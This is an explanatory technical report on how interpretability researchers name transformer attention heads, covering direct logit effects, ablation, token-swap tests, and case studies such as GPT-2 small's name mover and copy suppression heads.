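# Naming attention heads from their strongest examples and direct logit effects, and why context-dependent heads are hard to name

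## What an attention head computes and how it gets a name

An attention head is the part of a transformer that moves information from one position in a text to another. Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all current language models, and a large one contains thousands of heads. Training sets the numbers inside each head, and nobody chooses its function in advance, so researchers have to work out afterwards what it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to turn trained networks back into steps a person can follow, have given many heads names, such as "previous token heads", "name mover heads" and "induction heads".

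A name of this kind is a short claim about a head's behaviour. It usually rests on the passages where the head acts most strongly and the output words whose scores it directly raises or lowers. Both kinds of evidence are informative and easy to collect, but neither shows whether the head responds to a particular word or to its context. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in naming heads.

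### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, or punctuation marks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is often a single token when a space precedes it but splits into "R" and "alph" when none does. The same word is therefore not always the same token, which matters for any claim that a head responds to a word.

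At every position, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and there are about 50,000 of them per position in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentiated values. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

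At each token position, the model keeps a running vector that Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. The vector has a few hundred numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for that token. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP reads the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector per vocabulary token, converts the running vector into logits.

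Each head and MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector at a position is the embedding plus the sum of those outputs. This makes it sensible to talk about one head at a time. Textbook descriptions of attention usually concatenate the results of all heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. Heads in the same layer operate independently. Each head often works with vectors of only 64 or 128 numbers, so it can read and write only a small part of what the residual stream holds.

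### One head, step by step

Take a head at position $i$ of a text, and let $x_1, \dots, x_i$ be the running vectors at all positions up to and including this one. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly adapted, the head first computes a score for each position $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

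$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d_h$ is the width of the head's channel. The query $W_Q x_i$ roughly describes the information sought at the current position, and the key $W_K x_j$ describes the information available at position $j$. Softmax over the scores gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1. This half of the head, called its QK circuit, determines where the head reads.

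The other half decides what the head writes. Two more learned matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, turn each running vector into something the head can add to the current position. Their product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, and the head's output is the weighted sum

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

This small example uses invented numbers and will come up again later. The text "Visit Paris," has three tokens: "Visit", "Paris" and the comma. The head attends from the comma, where plausible next words are "France" and "Texas", since each has a Paris. Its attention scores are 1.79 for "Visit", 1.10 for "Paris" and 0 for the comma. Exponentiating these gives about 6, 3 and 1, so the attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The residual stream in this example has only two dimensions.

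| Token read | Attention weight | What the OV circuit makes of it | Weighted | Length of the weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 0.6 | (0.2, 0) | (0.12, 0) | 0.12 |
| Paris | 0.3 | (8, 2) | (2.4, 0.6) | 2.47 |
| , | 0.1 | (−1, 2) | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 |

The head adds the sum of the weighted vectors, (2.42, 0.8), to the running vector at the comma. Most of the attention goes to "Visit", but that token contributes almost nothing to the sum.

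Elhage and colleagues make much of how cleanly the two circuits come apart. They propose a thought experiment. Run an attention-only model once and record every attention weight, then run it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because softmax was the only thing that made the heads non-linear. (The trick is exact only for models without MLP layers and with layer normalisation set aside, and that is what they analysed: toy models of one or two attention layers. They say openly that they had little grip on MLPs.)

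In the first layer, $x_j$ contains only the embedding of token $j$ and, in some designs, information about position. Position aside, the OV circuit produces the same output for "Paris" in every text, scaled by the attention weight. In later layers, earlier heads and MLP layers have added their results to the vector at "Paris", which may now contain information about France, a hotel booking or a Greek myth. The token is then only a rough label for what the head reads. Context can therefore affect a head's behaviour through the attention weights, which depend on both the attending and the attended position, or through the vectors the head reads, and it is often hard to tell from outside which is responsible.

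### Lists of strongest examples

Researchers usually find out what a unit in a network does by running a large sample of text through the model, recording how strongly the unit responds at each token, and reading the passages with the strongest responses. If the top twenty passages are all contracts, the unit gets a label related to contracts. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the automated form of this method, in which a second language model reads the top passages and writes the label, for instance "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s".

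The survey describes the best-known large test of such labels, in which GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL and a model then tried to predict each neuron's activity from its label alone. Only about 1,000 neurons, a third of one per cent, reached 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Feldhus and Kopf point out that even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the predicting model's skill at matching patterns rather than the quality of the label. A label that fits the twenty strongest passages may fit the next twenty thousand badly. They add that a description is limited by the dataset used to produce it, so the list will not include any behaviour that the sampled text does not trigger.

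Sorting examples is straightforward for a neuron, which has one activation per token. A head has an attention weight for every pair of positions and an output vector at each position, so researchers must reduce these to a single number before they can rank examples. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) list this among the reasons heads are harder to visualise than neurons in *HeadVis*, which presents a tool Anthropic built for examining the heads of its models. They also note that heads are high rank (many independent directions pass through them at once), compose two circuits, and act across a whole context window. The tool sorts example passages by their largest attention weight and ranks tokens by the average attention they send or receive. To find clusters of behaviour, it collects the pairs of tokens with the largest output norm, which is the length of the vector the head moves between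 them. Researchers can also rank by projection, which measures how far the output points in a chosen direction, such as the output vector of a given word.

These choices can change the name a head gets. In the invented example above, ranking by attention weight puts "Visit" first, and if the head does the same in other texts, it will look like a head that attends to the opening word. Ranking by output norm puts "Paris" first and suggests a head for place names. Ranking by projection on the direction for "France" suggests a head that predicts countries. The choice between maximum and average also matters, because a head that attends with weight 0.95 once in ten thousand tokens can top a list ranked by maximum and be absent from one ranked by average.

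The "Visit" row in the example imitates the behavior of heads in real models, which often attend to a default token when nothing in the text matches what they look for. For example, induction heads look for an earlier copy of the current token and attend to the first token of the text when there is no such copy. The value vector at the default token is small, so Elhage and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector before plotting it. Ferrando and colleagues likewise warn that attention weights alone don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply.

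A head can give a phrase a large attention weight and still write a vector whose direction barely affects the answer's score. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with two heads that read the phrase "Eiffel Tower" in a text where the right answer to a question is the name "Yuki". Head A gives the phrase an attention weight of 0.30 but barely changes the score of "Yuki". Head B gives it a weight of 0.08 and raises that score by 1.3. Ranking the heads by attention would therefore identify A as the retrieval head, while ranking them by effect on the answer would identify B.

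Gema and colleagues then tested which ranking finds the heads a model needs, using NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a fact in a long text and asks a question that requires some understanding of the fact, not just copying. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, disabling the 50 heads with the highest effect on the answer lowered the score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to 0.000. An older method picks heads by checking whether the token a head attends to is the token the model then produces, and disabling its top 50 left the score at 0.292. This comparison slightly overstates the new measure's advantage, because the two methods differ in more than what they measure. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by attention alone but kept the rest of their own procedure, the score fell to 0.148, most of the way to zero. In Gemma-3-27B, one of their six models, disabling the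 top 20 heads from the attention-only ranking lowered the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the new measure. Ranking heads by what they write seems safer on average, but it is not better in every model.

Lists of examples drawn from natural text can also mislead. In a one-layer model, how much a head attends depends on the current token and the source token, but what it writes depends only on the source token. Elhage and colleagues found that, as a result, a head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". Because people seldom write "keep in bay", a list of passages where the head helped the model would show only the two correct idioms. A reader would conclude that the head distinguishes between them, when it only makes both "mind" and "bay" likelier after "keep".

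### The direct logit effect

The other common source of names is what the head does to the next-word scores. Because the final running vector is a sum, the logits nearly are too, and a researcher can ask which part of a logit came from which head. The word "nearly" is there because of one step between the sum and the unembedding matrix, a layer normalisation. For a final vector $x$ it computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta ,$$

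where $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The logit of a word $w$ is the dot product of $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ with that word's output vector $u_w$. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are both linear, so they distribute over a sum without trouble. Dividing by $\sigma(x)$ is not, since $\sigma$ depends on all the components together.

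The standard remedy is to freeze it. Run the model on the text, note the value of $\sigma$ that actually occurred, and treat it as a constant. Ferrando and colleagues credit the observation that layer normalisation then becomes an affine map, a linear map plus a constant, which other weights can absorb. Write $\tilde u_w$ for the output vector after it has absorbed $\gamma$ and the subtraction of the mean:

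$$\tilde u_w = \gamma \odot u_w - \mathrm{mean}(\gamma \odot u_w)\,\mathbf{1} .$$

The logit then splits into one term for each thing ever added to the residual stream at that position, plus a leftover:

$$\text{logit}_w = \sum_{c} \frac{\tilde u_w \cdot c}{\sigma} + u_w \cdot \beta .$$

Here $c$ runs over the embedding, every head and every MLP layer. The leftover $u_w \cdot \beta$ is the same for every text, and *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) treats it as a fixed bias attached to each word. The term that belongs to a head with output $h_i$ is its direct logit effect on $w$. And since $h_i$ is itself a weighted sum over source positions, the effect splits once more:

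$$\frac{\tilde u_w \cdot h_i}{\sigma} = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,\frac{\tilde u_w \cdot W_{OV}\, x_j}{\sigma} .$$

Each term on the right is the head's contribution to the score of $w$ from reading position $j$. It depends on both circuits, since QK determines the attention weight and OV determines the written vector.

Suppose the model uses RMSNorm, a LayerNorm variant in many recent models that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Let the frozen scale be 2, and let the output vectors, with $\gamma$ absorbed, be (1, 0.5) for "France" and (0, 1) for "Texas". For "Paris" and "France", the result is (2.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 2 = 1.35.

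| Token read | Attention weight | Effect on "France" | Effect on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Paris | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.30 |
| , | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Whole head | 1.0 | 1.41 | 0.40 |

The head raises the logits of both "France" and "Texas". Only differences between logits affect the words' relative probabilities, so the useful figure is the difference between the two increases, 1.01, which multiplies the odds of "France" over "Texas" by about 2.7. Nearly all of the effect on "France" comes from "Paris", even though "Paris" has half the attention weight of "Visit". In practice, a researcher either computes the effect for every word in the vocabulary and looks at the highest and lowest values, or picks two competing words and tracks the difference.

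Freezing the scale preserves the differences in size between heads' outputs. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) describes the recipe as applying the final layer normalisation to a head's isolated output and then multiplying by the unembedding matrix. Read literally, this lets the normalisation compute a fresh scale from the head's own vector, which rescales every head's output to the same size. If a second head writes exactly a tenth of the vector in the example, the frozen scale correctly gives it an effect of 0.14 on "France", a tenth of the first head's 1.41. A fresh scale gives both heads an effect of 1.56, so the weak head looks as important as the strong one.

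Some authors leave out the normalisation. Elhage and colleagues did so for simplicity, and the formula Gema and colleagues use to score heads also has no $\sigma$. At a single position, omitting $\sigma$ does not change the order of the heads, because they all share the same positive divisor (though dropping $\gamma$ can change it). But $\sigma$ differs between positions, so an average taken without it gives too much weight to positions where $\sigma$ is large.

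A head's direct logit effect measures only what its output adds to the logits without passing through later layers. For a head in the last few layers, that may be most of its effect. A head in an early layer can matter a great deal even if its direct effect is almost zero, because other heads use its output.

### Removing a head and replacing its output

To measure a head's indirect effects as well, researchers replace its output while the model runs, let the later layers recompute, and see how the final output changes. Ferrando and colleagues classify these interventions by what replaces the head's output. Using a vector of zeros is usually called zero ablation, and using the head's average output over many texts is usually called mean ablation. Activation patching uses the head's output on one other text, chosen for contrast. It can test for a more specific effect, because with a well-chosen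 second text only one fact differs between the two runs. Zero ablation is the crudest method because it can push later layers into a state that no real text would produce, and the damage then reflects that state as much as the missing head.

Ablation is mainly useful in naming as a check on a guess made by other means. It can show that a head matters for a task without showing what the head does for it. It can also miss heads that matter, since another head may do the same work or compensate when the first is ablated. For example, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses where heads attend and their direct logit effects to infer their roles in a model that places digits in a grid, then tests that interpretation with mean ablation.

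Gema and colleagues needed such a check because their argument looks circular. They pick heads that push up the right answer, remove them, and find that the model does worse, but removing any heads that push up the right answer might have the same effect. So they also removed heads whose large contributions to the answer came mainly from parts of the text other than the hidden fact. Performance changed little, as it did when they removed heads at random. This answers the objection fairly well for the group of heads, but the evidence for single heads is weaker. On Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten heads with the highest scores were also in the top ten by activation patching. Gema and colleagues conclude that the heads work collectively and that one should not read the set as a list of individually indispensable heads, which is a good reason to be cautious about naming each one.

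### Words, surroundings and the token swap

Suppose a head's strongest examples all contain the word "dollars". The head might respond to that word wherever it appears, or it might respond to any mention of money in passages about the United States, which usually use the word "dollars". These two behaviors call for different names, but the list of strongest examples is the same for both.

In this report, a head is *lexical* if its behaviour towards a token depends only on which token it is, and *contextual* if its behaviour towards the same token changes with the surrounding text or with relations between tokens. These are working definitions, and usage varies. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on finding the heads that a task needs, uses "context-sensitive" in a different sense. It counts a head as context-sensitive if the head's activations differ between a prompt and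 a corrupted version of it, such as "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" with "That Person" in place of "So Emily". A head that writes "female name" whenever it reads "Emily", whatever the sentence, passes this test but is lexical by the definitions here. The difference does no harm when deciding which heads to keep, which is the purpose of *APP*, but it matters a lot when naming them.

They nonetheless apply the basic tool, the *token swap test*, to their prompts. The test replaces one or more tokens in a text, keeps everything else the same, and measures how the head's activity changes. The following table gives invented responses for three heads, where the measure could be attention, output norm or a direct logit effect. The words are "dollars" (A) and "pesos" (B), and the contexts are a passage about a shop in Chicago (1) and one about a shop in Mexico City (2).

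| Head | A in context 1 | B in context 1 | A in context 2 | B in context 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Contextual, surroundings only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relational | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The lexical head responds to "dollars" anywhere, and the next head responds to any currency in the Chicago passage. The relational head also depends on context, and it responds when the currency fits the place.

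The obvious test is to change "dollars" to "pesos" in the Chicago passage. The lexical and relational heads both drop from 2.0 to 0.1, so a researcher who stops here will call both of them dollar heads. Averaging over many texts makes the problem worse. If both contexts are equally common, the relational head's mean response is 1.05 to either word, and it appears not to respond to the choice of currency at all. If most shops in the corpus are American, a list of the head's strongest examples would make it look like a dollar head again.

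The contexts have to vary too. Putting "dollars" into the Mexico City passage separates the lexical head, which stays at 2.0, from the relational one, which falls to 0.1. The fourth cell is still needed. Without it the relational head looks just like a head that fires for "dollars" in American passages and for nothing else, and only "pesos" in Mexico City tells them apart. The arithmetic for this is the interaction term that statisticians use. With $m(A,1)$ for the response to word A in context 1, it is

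$$I = m(A,1) - m(B,1) - m(A,2) + m(B,2) .$$

$I$ is 0 for the lexical head and for the head that follows only the surroundings, because neither requires considering the word and the context together. It is 3.8 for the relational head and 1.9 for the narrow head, which fires only on "dollars" in Chicago. Real heads will fall somewhere in between, so comparing the size of $I$ with the separate effects of word and context is more informative than a yes-or-no answer.

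A swap can also mislead in two other ways. It may change the number of tokens and so shift every later position; Andersen and colleagues open their sentence about Emily with "So" to keep the two versions the same length. It can also change the attention weight on a word without changing that word's score, because the weights have to sum to 1. In the earlier example, replacing "Visit" in "Visit Paris," with a word whose score is 0 makes the exponentiated scores 1, 3 and 1. The weight on "Paris" doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, and its effect on "France" doubles with it, although the score for "Paris" is the same. Judged by its attention weights, this head would look contextual even if each of its scores depended on a single word. It helps to compare the scores before softmax as well as the weights after it.

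An experiment by Luger and colleagues fills in one column of such a table. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A head that responds only to "Ivory Coast" could produce that drop, so they tried other names. Lusaka, the Zambian capital, gave 0.10, while the other 51 African countries mostly gave clearly higher weights, with a median of 0.27. These results rule out a head for "Ivory Coast" alone and suggest that the weight is low when the country is the one the passage is about and higher when it isn't. But the passage was the same throughout, so a head that treats Zambian names differently in every text would produce much the same weights. Ruling that out requires repeating the test in passages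 about other countries.

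## The name-moving heads of GPT-2 small: names from direct effects on the output

Many head names in use today go back to a study of one kind of sentence in one small model, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so they called the task indirect object identification.

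The task has only two plausible answers, so Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance with a single number, the logit difference (the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name). They built their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the average difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name, and the model preferred that name 99.3% of the time.

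### Which heads write the answer

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, a narrower form of activation patching, to find the heads that produce the answer. They ran the model on a normal sentence and on a second version with three unrelated names, so that no repeated name indicated which one was the recipient. They then ran the normal sentence again, replacing one head's output with its output from the second version, but only along routes from that head to the logits that didn't pass through another head. If the logit difference fell, the head had been directly supporting the right name. These routes can pass through later MLP layers, so the measure is slightly broader than the direct logit effect.

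Only a few of the 144 heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, both counted from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally work against the right answer.

Wang and colleagues next looked at where the three helpful heads attend. From the last word of the sentence, the heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The researchers guessed that each head attends to a name and copies it, and they called these heads "name mover heads".

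They first checked the guess by plotting the attention weight on a name against the head's direct logit effect on that name, calculated without the final normalisation, for 500 samples. The correlation was above 0.81. This fits the guess, but the plot covers only names that occurred in these sentences, and it doesn't separate what a head writes from how much it attends.

A second check, the copy score, isolates the OV circuit. Let $x_n$ be the running vector at a name $t_n$ just after the first MLP layer, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix. The copy score is the share of names that come back among the five highest-scoring words when the head gives the name all its attention:

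$$\text{copy score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,t_n \in \text{top-5}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(W_{OV}\,x_n)\big)\right]$$

With 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that what a name mover writes depends on which name it reads, whatever the sentence. But the score doesn't measure where the head attends, and Wang and colleagues computed it only for names, so it doesn't show whether the heads also copy other words.

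### How context decides which name gets copied

A head that copies any name it attends to needs something to steer it towards "Mary" and away from "John". Wang and colleagues found that four heads in layers 7 and 8 do this. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and their output changes the name movers' queries. When the researchers patched these heads, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". They therefore named these four heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".

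The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from John using both the name itself and the position where it first appeared, but position has the larger effect. The position information comes from earlier heads that detect the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues patched in those earlier heads' outputs from sentences with altered position information, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with a different subject's name in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

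Replacing "John" with "Peter" in both places barely changes the steering, because the steering depends mostly on a name being repeated and on where it first appeared. A researcher who swapped single names would therefore learn what the name movers copy but almost nothing about why they copy that name. In the terms used here, a name mover has a lexical OV circuit and contextual attention, and the label "name mover" describes only the OV circuit.

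If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time. An extra sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. It keeps 87% of the logit difference when every other head's output is replaced by its average, so it is a fairly good description of how the model does this task. But it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently, and found some that left the logit differences of the two up to 3.09 apart, nearly the size of the original logit difference.

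### The negative name movers under ordinary text

Like the name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction to the names they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the copy score was 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. They named these heads negative name movers, and speculated that such heads make the model's predictions less confident, which avoids high loss in training when the predictions are wrong.

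*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why training would produce a head that lowers the right answer. It studies 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. When earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come again, 10.7 attends back to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict a second "love", and 10.7 lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In the names task, earlier heads copy "Mary", so 10.7 lowers its logit too, even though "Mary" is the right answer.

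McDougall and colleagues first sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had its greatest effect, and counted a case as copy suppression if it met a condition for each of the three steps. About 80% did. They then examined the weights and found that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head lowers most. To test attention, they gave the head a query made from one token's output vector, which imitates a model about to predict that token, and compared the scores of all tokens as keys. The predicted token scored highest in 95.7% of cases.

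Their main result comes from an ablation that removes everything except the proposed mechanism. From each vector that 10.7 writes, they kept only the part that lowers the score of the word it came from. They also kept only the contributions from the 5% of earlier words that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They compared the outcome with removing the head's whole direct effect:

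$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Here $D$ is the average KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With both restrictions in place, 76.9% of the head's effect remained. Restricting only where the head reads left 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes left 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes.

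That is a much better basis for a name than a single task gives, but the figure covers only the head's direct effect, which is most of its influence on the model's loss but not all of it. The description also fits best where the head acts most strongly. In the top one per cent of positions, it explained 88.1% of that effect. McDougall and colleagues say they can't predict exactly when, or how much, the head will suppress a word.

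By then, head 10.7 had several possible names. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it does the reverse of an induction head and lowers the logit of the token that followed the earlier copy. Researchers call such heads anti-induction heads, and 10.7 had the highest score in GPT-2 small both on this measure and on copy suppression in the names task. It also makes the model less overconfident, yet McDougall and colleagues report that, surprisingly, removing its direct effect takes GPT-2 small from overconfident to slightly underconfident. They consider the name "calibration head" but leave the question open, because better calibration could be the reason training produced the head or a side effect of suppressing copies.

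That report does not fit their own head-by-head measurement, in which head 10.7 lowers overconfidence, so the calibration evidence is a poor basis for naming the head in any case.

Copy suppression is also a clear case of head behavior that no single word explains, because the head's attention depends on whether an earlier word matches the word the model is about to predict. The head acts when both words are "love" or both are "war", but it should be mostly inactive when one is "love" and the other is "war". Swapping only the earlier word would miss this relational pattern.

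### Were the same heads recalling facts?

The two negative heads also appear in *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which tested GPT-2 small's recall of facts with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from training. Across 10,000 such prompts, each built on a fact the model gets right without the false statement, it favoured the copied word in 96% of cases.

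Ortu and colleagues scored each head by its direct effect on the copied word minus its direct effect on the true word. The three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, were among the heads that most favoured the copied word. The copied words were mostly places, languages and organisations, so "name mover" was too narrow a label. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together made up about 70% of all the contributions in favour of the true word.

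These two heads attend mainly to the false word and lower its logit, so calling them fact recallers would be misleading. Their contribution to the logit of "Apple" was below the average for their layers. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied by five the attention weight that each of the two heads gives to the false word, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%.

In their re-examination *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025), Campregher, Chen and colleagues asked whether the heads suppress false statements in particular or copying in general. They changed only the false word in the prompts, replacing it with the true one, so that the model read that Apple developed the iPhone and then had to complete the same sentence. Strengthening a head that suppresses copying should make the right answer less likely here, while strengthening one that targets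 falsehoods should do no harm.

Strengthening the heads made correct completions less frequent. In GPT-2 small, the share of correct completions fell below 90% when the heads' attention was multiplied by five, and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model in which Ortu and colleagues had found three comparable heads, multiplying the attention by ten brought the share below 70%, and the model mostly produced "the" or "also" instead.

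Another of their tests partly explains the original gain. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject of the sentence already contained the true answer. With the heads strengthened tenfold, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. In those others, 45% of its completions were neither the true word nor the false one. Much of what looked like recall was the model copying the true answer from the subject once the heads had suppressed the false one. The difference between the two groups of prompts was much smaller in Pythia-6.9B, which seems to recall more facts.

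General copy suppression is the better reading, because the results can be explained without heads that distinguish true words from false ones. The test with true statements can't rule out that the heads suppress false words somewhat more than true ones, since memory and copying both favour the right word in those prompts, which leaves a larger lead for the heads to reduce. The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. Campregher and colleagues say that Ortu and colleagues consider these factual recall heads, but Ortu and colleagues describe their result as consistent with copy suppression.

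Much of the confusion comes from how each experiment scored the head. The copied word is the right answer in the names task, so a head that suppresses it counts as working against the answer. In the "Redefine" prompts the copied word is wrong, so the same behaviour counts as support for the facts. Both experiments measured the direct effect correctly, but the names were wrong because they described whether the head helped or hurt the correct answer in that task.

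Even the name "copy suppression" may imply more uniform behaviour than heads in larger models show. Campregher and colleagues split the prompts by the kind of answer they called for, and in Pythia-6.9B some heads that mattered a lot for one kind hardly mattered for another. Two heads, 18.10 and 24.5, favoured the copied word in some categories and the true word in others. Their average effects over all prompts were 0.00 and 0.03, so a ranking by average would discard both, although the effect of 24.5 had a standard deviation of 0.78 across prompts.

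### When a later head cancels an earlier one

A head's direct logit effect includes everything the head writes, even if a later head removes it. For example, the invented "Visit Paris," head writes (2.42, 0.8) and has a direct effect of 1.41 on "France". If a head two layers later reads that vector and writes (−2.42, −0.8), its direct effect on "France" is −1.41. The two effects sum to zero, and the final logits are the same as if neither head had written anything.

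A researcher who named the heads from their direct effects would call the first a France promoter and the second a France suppressor. Both names would be wrong if the first head wrote its vector for the layers in between to use, and the second clears that vector away afterwards, whatever it contains. Janiak and colleagues reported this kind of erasure in 2023 in gelu-4l, a four-layer model.

Patching one head's output and letting the later layers recompute can show whether a second head's contribution depends on the first. If it does, the two effects should be interpreted together, and neither should be used alone to name a head.

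GPT-2 small has a partial version of this in the names task. The name movers raise "Mary", and the copy suppression heads respond by lowering it. McDougall and colleagues found that the name movers entirely control this response. The suppression is too weak to change the model's first choice, so the label "name mover" still fits, but a name mover's direct effect overstates what it adds to the final answer. The two copy suppression heads also interact. Once 10.7 has lowered a word, the model predicts it less strongly, so 11.10 has less to suppress.

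### When other heads make up for a missing one

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once in the names task, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the answer. They called the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the ablation backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these closely resembled name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one attended more to the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

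Part of the compensation follows from copy suppression. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference and the suppressors respond by subtracting 2. Remove the name movers and there is nothing left to suppress, so the difference falls by 1 instead of 3. McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the real effect arises this way. For each later head $c$ they compared its direct contribution before the removal, $x_c$, with its contribution afterwards, $y_c$, and computed its share of the repair:

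$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. The backup heads work differently, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it. Once the name movers are gone, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. What triggers the change is still unclear. When McDougall and colleagues removed the direction that stands for the correct name from the name movers' signal, most backup heads behaved much as before, so they must respond to something else in that signal.

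Wang and colleagues guessed that compensation comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, in a weaker form, in Pythia models trained without it. They also cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on self-repair in larger models with other architectures, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to GPT-2.

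A small drop after ablation does not refute the name "name mover", because these heads do write the answer in the intact model and other heads compensate when they are removed. A backup head has little direct effect until other heads are disabled, so a ranking by direct effect either leaves it unnamed or, if made after ablation, names it for what it does in a damaged model. That name does not settle what the head does in ordinary text, and the variety among the eight backup heads suggests that they do different things there.

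### Readers, brakes and copiers in larger models

A recent account of this type concerns in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies three base models with three to four billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each prompt lists short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "bar" for a complaint about cold soup and "foo" for a pleasant evening, and the model has to label a new sentence. The model's score is its margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one, measured in nats. A margin of 0.68 nats means odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of the correct label.

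They sort the heads that act at the end of the prompt into three main groups, called readers, copiers and brakes. About ninety readers in the upper layers attend to labels that followed sentences of the same class as the new one. Copiers in the last six layers turn the information the readers collect into logits. About two dozen brakes lower the logit of the most recent label, much as the negative heads of GPT-2 do, which keeps the model from simply repeating that label.

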